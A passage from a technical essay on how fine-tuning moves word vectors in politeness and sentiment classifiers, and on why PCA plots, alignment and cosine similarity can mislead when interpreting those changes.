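They also removed punctuation, stop words and word forms that occurred fewer than 50 times before training. Stop words are very common words that researchers often treat as uninformative, usually including "you", "what" and "why". Removing punctuation and stop words may be harmless for film reviews, but for politeness it would delete the words that mark the Direct question strategy and both second-person strategies, as well as the repeated question marks that Aubakirova and Bansal found. We therefore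 can't learn from these experiments how such words move.

A further theorem shows that if the word vectors stay frozen after their first step and **p** settles on a direction, attention comes to select every word that occurs with only one label. The theorem assumes that each text contains exactly one such word and that all its other words are perfectly balanced between the labels. It also requires extremely wide vectors, with more than 10⁶⁶ coordinates under the stated conditions for just four texts of five words each.

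Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only how often words occur with each label and leaves out how a model learns relations between words. Twelve of the twenty politeness strategies depend on a phrase or on a word's position, so the theory explains little about them.

### What the surrounding words add

"Thanks" and "hi" have the same signed frequency in the example, but in a real corpus they would appear near different words, with "thanks" often before "for" and "hi" often before a name. Whether such differences affect the word vectors depends on what the network has to predict and whether it can combine words.

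Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, worked this out for a model that adds up the word vectors and can choose among many labels. For small initial values, the vector of word *s* moves at a rate of roughly

*r*ₛ **U**ᵀ (**l**ₛ − (1/*V*) **U** **E** **c**ₛ)

plus some smaller terms. Here *r*ₛ is the share of texts that contain the word, and **l**ₛ lists the probability of each label in those texts. **c**ₛ lists the probability that each other word is in them too. **E** is the table of word vectors, **U** has one output vector for each label, and *V* is the size of the vocabulary.

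With only two labels, the part with **l**ₛ again amounts to signed frequency. The part with **c**ₛ contains the product of **U** and **E**, which both start small, so early in training the words that appear with a word affect its vector less than its labels do.

To tell the two influences apart, Yao and Xu trained small networks on addition problems, treating the numbers as words with no built-in order. Each problem had a number and two "anchors" between 11 and 20, and the label was the sum.

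- In one version every anchor appeared with the same range of numbers, so a larger anchor went with larger sums. The anchors' vectors soon arranged themselves in numerical order.
- In another version the researchers chose the numbers so that all anchors had the same distribution of sums and differed only in the numbers that accompanied them. The anchors' vectors still fell into order, but took longer.
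- In a version with modular addition, where sums wrap round like hours on a clock, the anchors differed neither in their labels nor in their companions, only in how the two went together. A model that just added the vectors failed to learn this task, and its anchors all ended up pointing in almost the same direction. A network with a non-linear step after the addition learned it and put the anchors in order.

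The version with identical sums shows that two words can end up with different vectors even when they occur with each label equally often. This matters for reading a plot, but it doesn't explain the separation of Gratitude from Greeting in the averaging classifier. With two labels and a fixed **v**, surrounding words can change how far a word moves along the line but can't move it off the line.

The same analysis helps explain why pre-trained vectors already have so much structure. In a language model the label is the next word, so training moves the vectors of words with similar continuations in similar ways. Yao and Xu trained models with the architecture of Qwen2.5, a family of language models, on parts of the Pile, a large text collection. Pairs of words with similar next-word distributions tended to have similar vectors, and the match was best for the most similar pairs. They leave attention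 out of their analysis and caution that an estimate from one collection of text may not carry over to other models, because it depends on the initial values and the actual training data.

Word2vec, which also predicts words from their neighbours, presumably gets much of its structure in the same way.

### Simple associations first, context later

*Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) followed word vectors through training and found that early on, they reflected how each word on its own relates to the label. Later they also reflected how the word relates to the label in combination with one other word, and then with more. What an "after" projection shows may therefore depend on when in training it is made.

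The proposed explanation depends on the word vectors starting close to zero. A word's own label statistics influence its vector without being multiplied by any other word's vector, but the influence of a combination of words is multiplied by the vector of each other word in it. While the vectors are close to zero, each extra factor makes the influence much smaller. This reduction disappears as the vectors grow.

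In one experiment, a network learned to add two numbers between 1 and 40. After 100 passes through the data, the numbers lay in a smooth order on a principal component plot. After 1,100 passes, the odd and even numbers had also separated. A reader who saw only one of these plots could miss the role of parity or conclude that the network needed it to do addition.

With modular addition, every number has the same label statistics on its own. The early vectors all pointed in nearly the same direction, and the network made no progress until the statistics of pairs began to take effect. Similarly, "please" in the four requests carries no information about the label on its own, but it does when it follows "could you" or starts a command. By analogy, its vector should change late, and only in a network that can combine words.

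Yao and colleagues also trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters on 36 billion words and word pieces, and tracked the 200 most frequent. The similarity between their vectors and their next-word distributions rose to a peak early in training, then fell and leveled off above zero. This fits the proposed order, at least for the first stages.

They also found that a network with attention but no other non-linear layer developed clearly structured vectors for modular addition but still failed to solve the task. A network that could solve it learned faster in the early stage with fixed random vectors than with trainable ones. So a plot showing structure in the embedding table doesn't prove that a network can perform a task, and a network doesn't always need that structure to start learning one.

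They also report that changing only the random seed, which determines the initial values, can substantially change how the vectors are arranged. A before-and-after plot from a single run is therefore hard to rely on. However, their networks started from random vectors, and starting every run from the same pre-trained vectors might reduce the variation.

### A convolutional network that starts from word2vec

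The theoretical results above all assume small or random initial vectors and very simple networks. The politeness CNN differs on both counts.

The pre-trained start is the smaller problem. In the averaging classifier, the push on a word depends on its vector's position only through the output *f*. The formula for the first step therefore also holds for word2vec vectors, provided **v** starts small enough to keep the outputs near zero. With these vectors, training adds a displacement to an existing arrangement. The argument for the order in *Context Staircase*, however, requires small vectors, so it may not apply to a network whose word vectors start at a normal size.

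Filters make a bigger difference, because a CNN has no single **v**. When a word is in a filter's winning window, training moves the word's vector along the filter's weights for the word's position in that window, scaled by the filter's weight in the final layer.

Suppose the filter from the earlier example, with weights (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) for its three slots, has a weight of 1 in the final layer. In the polite request "Could you please say more", the winning window is "could you please". The push on "could" is proportional to (2, 0), on "you" to (0, 1) and on "please" to (1, 0). This filter does not move "say" or "more". Although all three words in the window contribute to the same polite phrase, "you" moves at right angles to the other two.

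A second request, "Please say more", is impolite. Its label is negative and "please" is in the first slot, so the push on "please" is proportional to (−2, 0). If both requests count equally, the total push on "please" is proportional to (−1, 0), towards the impolite side of this filter. The word's vector therefore moves in a CNN even though the word occurs once in each class and so has a signed frequency of zero.

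This might explain why modal verbs moved away from "hi" and "great" in the politeness study. A filter for "could you" would push "could" in a direction that suits its own slot, which need not be the direction in which other filters push greetings and praise. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Kim published an early look at how training changes word vectors in 2014. One version of his sentence classifier had two copies of every word2vec vector, one frozen and one fine-tuned. After training it on film-review sentences, he listed the four nearest neighbours of a few words in each copy, by cosine similarity.

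| Word | Neighbours in the frozen copy | Neighbours in the fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| bad | good, terrible, horrible, lousy | terrible, horrible, lousy, stupid |
| good | great, bad, terrific, decent | nice, decent, solid, terrific |
| n't | os, ca, ireland, wo | not, never, nothing, neither |
| exclamation mark | 2,500, entire, jez, changer | 2,500, lush, beautiful, terrific |
| comma | decasia, abysmally, demise, valiant | but, dragon, a, and |

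The first two rows are what we would expect from signed frequency. "Good" and "bad" occur in similar sentences, so word2vec puts them close together. In reviews they go with opposite labels, so fine-tuning moves them apart. "Great" also dropped out of the list for "good", while "nice" and "solid" came in. Kim regards "nice" as closer to "good" in sentiment, which is reasonable, but it would have seemed just as reasonable for "great" to stay on the list.

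In the row for "n't", the neighbours after training are other negations. If the network had sorted words purely by label, one might expect "n't" to be near general signs of a bad review, such as "awful". A plausible reason for the grouping is that some filters had come to respond to the word2vec vectors for "not" and "never", and that training moved "n't" to where it would activate the same filters. If so, fine-tuning can group words by their function in a phrase as well as by the class they indicate.

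The table has only five words, which Kim presumably chose because they were instructive, and a few of the neighbours look accidental, such as "dragon" for the comma. New neighbours also don't necessarily mean much better predictions. On this dataset, the model with fine-tuned vectors correctly classified only about seven more of the 1,821 test sentences than the model with frozen ones.

### How far words move under different optimizers

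Plain gradient descent moves a word's vector twice as far if the word has twice the signed frequency. Most people who train neural networks use an optimizer that rescales the gradient, which changes these distances.

Adam, a very common choice, keeps a running average of the gradient for each coordinate and another of the squared gradient. It moves the coordinate by the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. On the first step both averages contain a single value, *h* and *h*², once Adam has corrected for their starting at zero. The ratio is then *h*/√(*h*²), which is 1 or −1 unless the gradient is zero or vanishingly small. So every coordinate that has a gradient moves by about the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001 and 300 coordinates, the length of the movement is

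0.001 × √300 ≈ 0.017

however large or small the gradient is.

"Thanks" and "edit" would therefore move equally far on the first step, though one has twice the signed frequency of the other. "Please" would not move in the example because its gradient is zero. In real data, hardly any word occurs equally often in polite and impolite requests, and a word with 501 polite and 500 impolite occurrences would also move by 0.017 if the step used all the requests at once.

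Later steps restore part of the difference. A coordinate whose gradient keeps the same sign keeps moving at nearly full speed, while one whose gradient often changes sign moves less, because positive and negative gradients largely cancel in the running average. Rare words still move further than they would under plain gradient descent. Networks usually train on small batches of texts, and a word gets a new gradient only from batches that contain it. Suppose one word occurs in every batch and another in one batch out of 30, with gradients of the same size and sign. The rare word moves 1/30 as far as the common one (3%) under plain gradient descent, but about 1/√30 as far (18%) in the long run under Adam with its usual settings.

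Wu and colleagues proved their lemma for plain gradient descent but ran their experiments with AdamW, a variant of Adam, at a learning rate of 0.01. For a word vector with 2,048 coordinates, the first step has a length of about 0.45, nearly half that of a typical starting vector if the experiments started from the same kind of random vectors as the theory. Word vectors were still associated with labels at the end of training, so the association evidently doesn't depend on the exact first step that the lemma describes. Kim used Adadelta, which also rescales gradients by running averages.

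A long arrow on a before-and-after plot is poor evidence that a word matters to the classifier. Under Adam, the arrow may be long just because the word's vector took many steps in a consistent direction. A rare word can have a short arrow even if it strongly affects the classifier's decision.

### Words that do not move

A word that never occurs in the training data doesn't affect the training loss, so the gradient for its vector is always zero. Wu and colleagues therefore leave such words out of their analysis. Weight decay, an optional setting that shrinks all the network's parameters slightly at each step, can still change the vectors of absent words.

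Fine-tuning pre-trained vectors can separate synonyms. If "thanks" is in the training requests and "obliged" isn't, fine-tuning moves "thanks" and leaves "obliged" at its word2vec position. The distance between them changes, although the network has learned nothing about "obliged". The filters also adapt to the new position of "thanks" during training, so the classifier may benefit less from the two words' original similarity when a later request contains "obliged".

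Of the 16,185 words in Kim's film-review data, 1,347 had no pre-trained word2vec vector and started from random numbers. Any meaningful arrangement of these words must come from training on the labelled task. Kim counts the exclamation mark and the comma among them, which is why their nearest neighbours look random when the vectors are kept frozen. Strings such as "?????" in the politeness data may well have started the same way. If so, their position after training would be better evidence of learning than the position of "great", which started from a pre-trained vector.

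Some words occur in the training data, but their vectors hardly move. In a CNN, a word's vector gets no update from a request if the word is outside every filter's highest-scoring window. Attention can have a similar effect. Yao and colleagues trained an attention model on sequences of eight numbers in which only one number determined the label. The attention on the other seven soon fell almost to zero, and their vectors changed little after that.

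Absent words are also a useful control for a plot. Without weight decay, their vectors are identical before and after training, so their two points should coincide. If they don't, the axes have changed between the two plots, and this change causes some of the apparent movement of the other words.

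## How principal component projections are made and compared

The axes of a before-and-after plot are two directions in the space of the word vectors, and when each vector has 300 numbers, there are endless pairs of directions to choose from. Depending on the pair, the same training run can appear to have changed nothing or to have cleanly separated polite words from impolite ones. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks a pair by rule, but the result depends on which vectors are included.

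### From a table of vectors to a plot

Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) set out the standard calculation in *Principal component analysis*. For word vectors, it starts from a table **X** with one row per word and one column per coordinate. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) uses the same layout.

1. Choose the *n* words whose vectors will form the rows.
2. Centre the table by subtracting each column's average from every number in the column. The cloud of points then has its middle at zero.
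3. Compute the covariance matrix **S** = **X**ᵀ**X**/*n*. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. (Software often divides by *n* − 1, which changes neither the directions nor the percentages below.)
4. Find the leading directions. The variance of the words along a direction **a** of length 1 is **a**ᵀ**Sa**. The first principal component is the direction that makes this as large as possible, and the second is the best direction perpendicular to the first. Each satisfies **Sa** = *λ***a**, where *λ* is the variance along it.
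5. Plot each word at the coordinates **x** · **a**₁ and **x** · **a**₂, where **x** is its centred vector.
6. Report the share of variance that the plot keeps, which is (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂) divided by the sum of all the *λ*s.

If **a** satisfies the equation, so does −**a**. The sign of each component is therefore arbitrary, and two programs can produce mirror images of the same plot. When Aubakirova and Bansal place "thanks" on the positive side, "positive" can only mean the side where other polite words appear.

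Some software also divides each column by its standard deviation, which makes sense when the columns are in different units, such as grams and metres. The coordinates of a word vector have no units, and rescaling them separately would change the distances between words.

The choice of words in step 1 matters because PCA finds the largest differences among the rows it gets. In a whole vocabulary, those differences may reflect topic or grammar. Among twenty words picked for being polite or impolite, the largest difference is much more likely to be politeness. A researcher can also fit the directions on the whole vocabulary and plot only the key words. Aubakirova and Bansal don't say which words they used for the fit.

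### Old directions, new directions or both

A before-and-after plot uses two tables of word vectors, and its maker must choose which will determine the axes. An example with four words, each with three coordinates, shows how this choice affects the plot. As in the averaging classifier, training in this example moves polite words one way along a single direction and impolite words the other way.

| Word | Before training | After training |
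|---|---|---|
| thanks | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 3) |
| hi | (−2, 1, 0) | (−2, 1, 3) |
| why | (2, −1, 0) | (2, −1, −3) |
| what | (−2, −1, 0) | (−2, −1, −3) |

Every column averages zero in both tables, so centring changes nothing. Before training, the three coordinates have variances of 4, 1 and 0 and don't vary together, so the first two principal components are the first two coordinates, in that order. Training changes only the third coordinate. In a plot that keeps these components, every "after" point therefore lands on its "before" point, although each word has moved by 3.

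The covariance matrix of the new vectors has the rows (4, 0, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (0, 3, 9). Multiplying it by (0, 1, 3) gives (0, 10, 30), which is 10 times (0, 1, 3), so this is a principal direction with a variance of 10. Scaled to length 1, it is about (0, 0.32, 0.95). The only other principal direction with any variance is along the first coordinate, where the variance is 4. On the first component, "thanks" and "hi" now have a coordinate of 3.16, and "why" and "what" have −3.16, so the plot separates the polite words from the impolite ones.

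For the joint fit, we put all eight vectors into one table. The third coordinate then has a variance of 4.5 and a covariance of 1.5 with the second. The first component becomes (0, 0.35, 0.94), with a variance of 5.05. The second component is again the first coordinate, with a variance of 4. Together, the two components keep 95% of the total variance of 9.5.

| Directions from | "thanks" before | "thanks" after | Movement on the plot | Variance kept, before | Variance kept, after |
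|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old vectors | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | 100% | 36% |
| New vectors | (0.32, 2) | (3.16, 2) | 2.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Both | (0.35, 2) | (3.16, 2) | 2.81 | 82% | over 99% |

In the first row, only the 36% indicates that the plot leaves something out. A researcher who reported only the variance kept for the old vectors would give a perfect score to a plot that shows none of the changes made by training.

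Running PCA separately on each table and overlaying the plots is worse than any of these. The horizontal axis then represents the first coordinate for the red points and politeness for the blue ones. "Hi" and "thanks" both moved by 3 in the same direction, but with the signs used here, "hi" appears to move 5.97, from (−2, 1) to (3.16, −2), and "thanks" only 1.53.

All three shared fits are legitimate, but they suit different questions. Directions fitted to the pre-trained vectors show how training rearranged words along contrasts that were already large. Directions fitted to the trained vectors show where words were before training on the contrasts that are large now. This second fit is the most likely to produce a striking picture, because it selects the directions in which the trained vectors are most spread out.

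A joint fit treats the two tables alike, but its components can reflect a shift that all the words share. If training moves every word by the same distance *D* in the same direction, the pooled table gains a variance of *D*²/4 along that direction. With a large shift, the first component may mainly separate "before" from "after". Centring each table on its own average removes the shared shift, but any word that training left in place will then appear to move.

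Researchers who track how word meanings change over centuries face the same choice. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, plotted the paths of words such as "broadcast", which once meant scattering seeds. They kept the surrounding words at their modern positions and let only the target word move. They call this a necessary approximation, since the surrounding words move too.

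### What distances on the plot guarantee

For any set of perpendicular directions of length 1, the squared distance between two words is the sum of their squared differences along each direction. With 300 coordinates the sum has 300 terms, and the plot keeps two of them. The other 298 can't be negative, so two words are at least as far apart in the full space as they are on the plot, and words that look close on the plot may be far apart.

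The guarantee requires the same scale on both axes. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues recommend fixing the aspect ratio at 1:1, which plotting software usually doesn't do by default.

A projection can even put distances in the wrong order. In the old directions, the trained vector for "thanks" is 2 away from "why" and 4 away from "hi", so "why" looks like its nearest neighbour. In the full space, "why" is 6.3 away and "hi" is still 4 away.

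The guarantee doesn't show whether words moved closer together or farther apart during training. Suppose two words are 3 units apart before training, entirely within the plane of the plot. After training, they are 1 unit apart in the plane and 5 units apart in a direction the plot leaves out. The plotted distance falls from 3 to 1, while the real distance rises to 5.1. The plotted distance can also rise while the real distance falls. So the plot in the politeness study can't establish that "hi", "appreciate" and "great" moved closer together, or that "could" and "would" moved apart. Calculating the distances from all 300 coordinates would settle both questions and take a few lines of code.

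The guarantee does apply to the movement of a single word if its positions before and after training are projected using the same directions and the same centre. In that case, the word moved at least as far as the length of its arrow.

The average squared distance between pairs of points is proportional to the total variance, so a plot that keeps 10% of the variance also keeps 10% of the average squared distance. Jolliffe and Cadima report that two components keep over 95% of the variance in a set of 88 fossil teeth with nine measurements each, so the plot closely preserves the original arrangement.

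Two principal components can keep very little of the variance in text vectors. de Bodt and colleagues used a language model to turn 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia into vectors of 768 numbers, and two components kept 6.6% of the variance. A typical distance on that plot is about √0.066, or 26%, of the distance between the original vectors. They describe the plot as fuzzy and lacking useful structure. In their example with human genomes, two components kept 5.8%, and one group that overlapped with others on the plot separated from them along the third component.

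### Fifteen random points

A plot can look informative even when it captures a low percentage of the variance. Fifteen vectors drawn at random in a space with very many dimensions will be nearly the same distance from one another. This arrangement is close to a regular simplex, the many-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, note that many real high-dimensional datasets are also close to it.

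After centring, fifteen points span at most fourteen dimensions. If the points form a perfect simplex, each dimension has the same variance, so any two keep 2/14 of the total, or 14%. Random points vary slightly more in some directions than in others by chance, and PCA picks the two directions with the most variance, so it keeps a little more than 14%. The share is typically about 19% for 300-dimensional vectors, and it falls towards 14% as the vectors' number of dimensions grows.

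Plotting software then zooms in until the fifteen points fill the frame. Some points will be close together and others isolated, and if they carry labels like "thanks" and "why", it is easy to think of an explanation for their positions. Three words chosen in advance land in the same quarter of such a plot by chance about one time in 16. Some match is likely when there are several groups of words to look for and both closeness and separation count as interesting.

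The politeness plot is about this small, since Aubakirova and Bansal discuss eleven words on it. Pre-trained vectors aren't random, so their plot presumably keeps more variance than a random one would. But even 25% would be only a little more than fifteen random vectors give. The number of words matters because two components would keep less than 1% of the variance in 10,000 random vectors of 300 numbers, so 25% there would be a sign of strong structure.

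### Why separate runs need a rotation

So far, both sets of vectors have come from one training run. Comparing vectors from two separate runs raises a further problem, because the same coordinate may represent different things in each run.

Word2vec learns a word vector **w** and a context vector **c** for each word, and its predictions depend only on the products **w** · **c**. Applying the same rotation to every vector leaves these products unchanged, so all orientations fit the data equally well. The random starting values determine which one a run reaches. *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* (2014) points out that two models trained on the same data can give words the same nearest neighbours but different coordinates.

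Suppose a second run produces the same four "before" vectors, but rotated by 90 degrees in the plane of the first two coordinates. "Thanks" is at (−1, 2, 0) instead of (2, 1, 0). A plot on shared axes would show it moving by 3.16, further than it moved in the training example, although its relations to the other words haven't changed.

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment undoes such a turn. If the columns of **A** are the word vectors from one run and those of **B** are the vectors of the same words from the other, it finds the matrix **Q** that minimises

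‖**QA** − **B**‖

under the condition **Q**ᵀ**Q** = **I**, which allows rotations and reflections but no stretching. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, gives the answer directly. It splits **BA**ᵀ into **UΣV**ᵀ, and the best **Q** is **UV**ᵀ.

Hamilton and colleagues aligned the vectors of successive decades this way before measuring how far each word had moved. Even after alignment, not all of the largest movements reflected clear changes of meaning. Of the ten English words that moved most between the 1900s and the 1990s, as measured with word2vec, they judged that seven had genuinely changed meaning. The other three were borderline cases or artifacts of the text collection, such as words from advertisements in fiction books.

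Procrustes alignment is still in use. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), on changes of meaning in Sinhala, uses 210 anchor words to rotate the vectors for each century to match those of the 13th. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), the method requires that both spaces have the same number of dimensions, that the researcher has pairs of corresponding items, and that the real difference between the spaces is close to a rotation. The last condition can hold for classifiers too. The same paper describes a 2021 experiment in which Procrustes aligned the later layers of convolutional networks with different random starts as accurately as a general linear map did.

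Vectors from before and after training in the same run don't need to be aligned. The trained vector is the starting vector plus all the updates, so each coordinate refers to the same direction throughout. Aligning them anyway can distort the comparison, because Procrustes alignment uses the rotation that makes the movement as small as possible. In the four-word example, it would turn the trained vector for "thanks" from (2, 1, 3) to (2, 3.16, 0). The word would then appear to have moved by 2.16 instead of 3, and along the second coordinate, which training never changed.

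Repeated runs of a fine-tuned classifier can start from the same word2vec vectors and so share the same coordinates, but their randomly initialized filters may move "thanks" in a different direction each time. Averaging its final positions over the runs could cancel most of the movement. It's safer to calculate the distances between words in each run and average those, since distances don't depend on orientation.

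### What t-SNE and UMAP change

Researchers often use t-SNE or UMAP instead of PCA when they want to find clusters. For each point, t-SNE turns distances in the full space into probabilities that the other points are its neighbours. It then arranges the points on the page so that distances there give similar probabilities. UMAP works similarly but pulls neighbours together more strongly, which makes clusters tighter.

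Both methods grouped the Wikipedia paragraphs into recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics, where PCA had shown no clear clusters. In the comparison by de Bodt and colleagues, t-SNE was best at keeping near neighbours together, while PCA and a method that tries to preserve all distances were best at keeping the overall arrangement.

However, the plot has no fixed directions and isn't guaranteed to preserve distances. The gap between two clusters may not reflect their distance in the full space, though *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly read it that way. The length of an arrow from a word's old position to its new one would have no clear meaning either.

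Bergam and colleagues proved that a perfectly clustered t-SNE plot can come from data with almost no separation between the clusters, because adding the same constant to all the squared distances doesn't change t-SNE's output. Starting from 200 equidistant points, they got very different plots by changing the squared distances by about 1%.

Repeating the projection is of limited help, because a pattern that appears in every run can still be noise. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) ran UMAP many times on each of 31 datasets and found that the plots varied a good deal on some datasets and hardly at all on others. One of the stable datasets was a featureless cloud of random points. Its combined plot from 1,000 runs looked almost identical to the plot from a single run, and both showed dense and sparse areas that reflected only noise.

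### Word vectors from translation and sentiment models

In *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA*, Musil (2019) measured how principal components relate to word classes such as noun, verb and adjective, a more systematic way to interpret them than looking at a few key words. He used Czech word vectors from translation models, word2vec and a sentiment classifier. For each class, he labelled every word 1 if it belonged to the class and 0 if it didn't, then calculated the correlation between these labels and the words' coordinates on each component.

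A separate test had shown little difference between the translation models and word2vec. Musil trained a small network to predict a word's class from its vector and tested it on words it hadn't seen. Accuracy was 93% to 98% for the translation models and 95% for word2vec, so the vectors from every model encoded word class.

The components differed. He looked most closely at the translation models without attention. In the model that translates from Czech, the first component separated verbs from nouns. In the model that translates into Czech, the first component separated adjectives from nouns, and the second separated verbs from both.

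In word2vec, the first two components showed no such pattern. Nouns and verbs separated only on the third to fifth components, where infinitives and modal verbs such as "must" also formed their own groups. An ordinary two-dimensional plot of the first two components would not have shown these groupings, even though a classifier could predict word class from the same vectors with 95% accuracy.

The sentiment classifier was a CNN of Kim's design, trained on comments from a Czech film website. Its word vectors weren't organised by word class. The largest correlation was 0.068, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variance. This was less than a tenth of the largest correlation in the translation models, though the vocabularies differed. The network that had predicted word class from the translation vectors failed to learn the task from the sentiment vectors.

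Musil plotted a random sample of words and concluded that the first component is polarity and the second is intensity. "Magnificent", "brilliant" and "Titanic" were at one end of the first component, and "stupidity", "worse" and the title of a poorly rated comedy were at the other. The number 95 was among the positive words because users rate films in percent. On the second component, "average" and "uninteresting" were far from "absolutely" and "biggest".

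We would expect a polarity axis if training pushes words along the label direction. The names of the components are less certain than the word-class results, because Musil chose them after reading the plotted words and didn't correlate the components with any ratings of polarity or intensity. The intensity axis needs particular care because the points form a triangle, with strongly positive and strongly negative words at two corners and bland words at the third. The second component could therefore partly measure how extreme a word is on the first. But "absolutely" and "biggest" sit at the intense end without being clearly positive or negative, which supports his reading.

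He also doesn't report how much variance the two components keep. He shows repeated runs for only one translation model, where three random starts produced the same pattern apart from a flipped sign. For the sentiment model, he shows one set of vectors and no "before" plot. A list of positive and negative words with human ratings would allow the correlation test he used for word classes. A list of politeness strategies would allow the same test for the politeness CNN, at least for the eight strategies that are mainly word lists.

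### What a projection should report

A reader first needs to know which words were used to fit the projection, which ones the plot shows, and whether the researcher chose them before or after seeing the result. The set should include neutral words and a few that never occur in the training data. If the words absent from the training data move on the plot, either the axes or the centring has changed.

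The report should also state whether the directions come from the old vectors, the new ones or both, and how the vectors were centred. If the conclusion depends on this choice, showing more than one fit is more honest than showing only the clearest. Axis labels should give the variance kept, as de Bodt and colleagues advise for PCA, and a before-and-after plot should give it separately for each set of vectors. De Bodt and colleagues also advise against further calculations on two-dimensional coordinates, so any distance that supports a claim should be calculated from the full vectors.

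Repeated training runs show which movements are due to chance. But a pattern can recur without meaning what it seems to mean, as the stable UMAP plots of random points show. For example, "could" and "you" might move in similar ways in every run, whatever the labels are, just because they often occur in the same requests.

A control with shuffled labels can separate this from learning about politeness. The researcher keeps all the requests and the same starting vectors, assigns the "polite" and "impolite" labels at random, and retrains the network. The words will still move, since training adjusts their vectors to fit the random labels, and words that share requests will still share updates. But the labels will no longer consistently link any word to politeness. Neither Aubakirova and Bansal nor Musil reports such a control.

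To test the comparison, the researcher would choose one measure in advance, such as the average change in distance among the polite words minus the average change between polite and neutral words. She would calculate it with the real labels and with each of 19 random shufflings of them. If the labels were unrelated to the changes in distance, the real labels would have a 1 in 20 chance of giving the most extreme value in the predicted direction.

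## Why closeness between word vectors does not reveal how a classifier decides

Aubakirova and Bansal plotted a projection of their trained word vectors, which distorts the distances between words. Exact distances, calculated from all 300 coordinates, still wouldn't show how their network tells polite requests from impolite ones. The network's decisions depend on the word vectors and the filters together, and a distance between two words involves only the vectors.

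### Identical outputs, different distances

A filter multiplies each word vector by a set of weights, so almost any change to the vectors can be cancelled by a matching change to the weights. Let **x** be a word vector, **w** a filter's weights for one slot of its window, and **A** any invertible matrix, which means that another matrix, **A**⁻¹, undoes its effect. Replace every **x** with **Ax** and every **w** with (**A**⁻¹)ᵀ**w**. Then

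(**A**⁻¹)ᵀ**w** · **Ax** = **w**ᵀ**A**⁻¹**Ax** = **w** · **x**

Every filter computes the same number as before at every position in every text, so the rest of the network needs no change. The new network gives every possible request the same politeness probability as the old one, but the distances between its word vectors can be very different.

For example, suppose "thanks" is (1, 1), "hi" is (1, −1) and a filter has weights (1, 0). Multiplying or dividing the second coordinate of every word by ten is an invertible change. The filter's weight on the second coordinate is zero, so its output stays the same without any adjustment.

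| Second coordinate | "thanks" | "hi" | Score of each word | Distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Multiplied by 10 | (1, 10) | (1, −10) | 1 | 20 | −0.98 |
| Divided by 10 | (1, 0.1) | (1, −0.1) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 |

From the vectors alone, the two words look like near-opposites in the second row and near-synonyms in the third. The compensation also works for filters that use the second coordinate. For example, a filter with weights (1, 0.5) scores "thanks" 1.5 and "hi" 0.5. After the tenfold stretch, its weights become (1, 0.05) and both scores stay the same.

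Pre-trained vectors have the same freedom, which goes well beyond rotations. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that the vectors in word2vec and in GloVe, another widely used set of pre-trained vectors, can be transformed by any invertible matrix and fit equally well. Of these transformations, only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling keep all the cosine similarities the same. By their formula, there are 45,149 independent ways to change the similarities between 300-dimensional vectors without affecting the fit.

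*Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) proves that, in a model with 300 dimensions, one could move the vectors of 300 words almost anywhere without changing how well the model fits any dataset. The 300 vectors must stay linearly independent, and all the others must be adjusted to compensate.

Hidden layers can be rearranged too. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its activations for 1,024 training images until the activations together looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image.

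Words can also be close together and have opposite effects. Take two words at (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0), only 0.2 apart. A filter with weights (100, 0) scores the first 10 and the second −10. In general, the difference between two words' scores obeys

|**w** · **x** − **w** · **y**| ≤ ‖**w**‖ × ‖**x** − **y**‖

where the double bars stand for length. A small distance therefore limits the difference in scores only if one also knows how long the filter's weight vector is. A large distance guarantees nothing, since it may lie in a direction that the filter ignores.

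Comparing the scores themselves would be more informative. Aubakirova and Bansal's network has 75 filters for each of three window lengths, which makes 75 × (3 + 4 + 5) = 900 slots. Each word therefore has 900 scores, which stay the same whatever **A** is. We would also need to multiply each score by its filter's weight in the final layer, because the scores can change without changing the output. This happens when a filter's weights and constant are doubled and its final-layer weight is halved, if the filters replace negative numbers with zero. Two words with similar weighted scores would have similar effects in the filters, at least before max pooling selects the highest-scoring windows.

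### Cosine similarity

Researchers often prefer cosine similarity to distance because it ignores vector length. As the table shows, that doesn't help here, because **A** also changes angles.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that the cosine similarity between vectors can change while the model's predictions stay the same. They studied a linear model that recommends films or goods. It predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying a vector for the user by a vector for the item. Training also penalises large numbers, to keep the model from fitting noise. If the penalty applies only to the results of these multiplications, a coordinate can be stretched in all the user vectors and shrunk in all the item vectors without changing the predictions or the penalty. In a model with as many dimensions as items, one such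 rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of exactly zero, meaning that no two items count as similar.

Penalizing each set of vectors separately, similar to weight decay, removes this freedom and makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique values are the best measure of similarity in meaning. They expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, because different layers may have different penalties, but their proofs cover only linear models.

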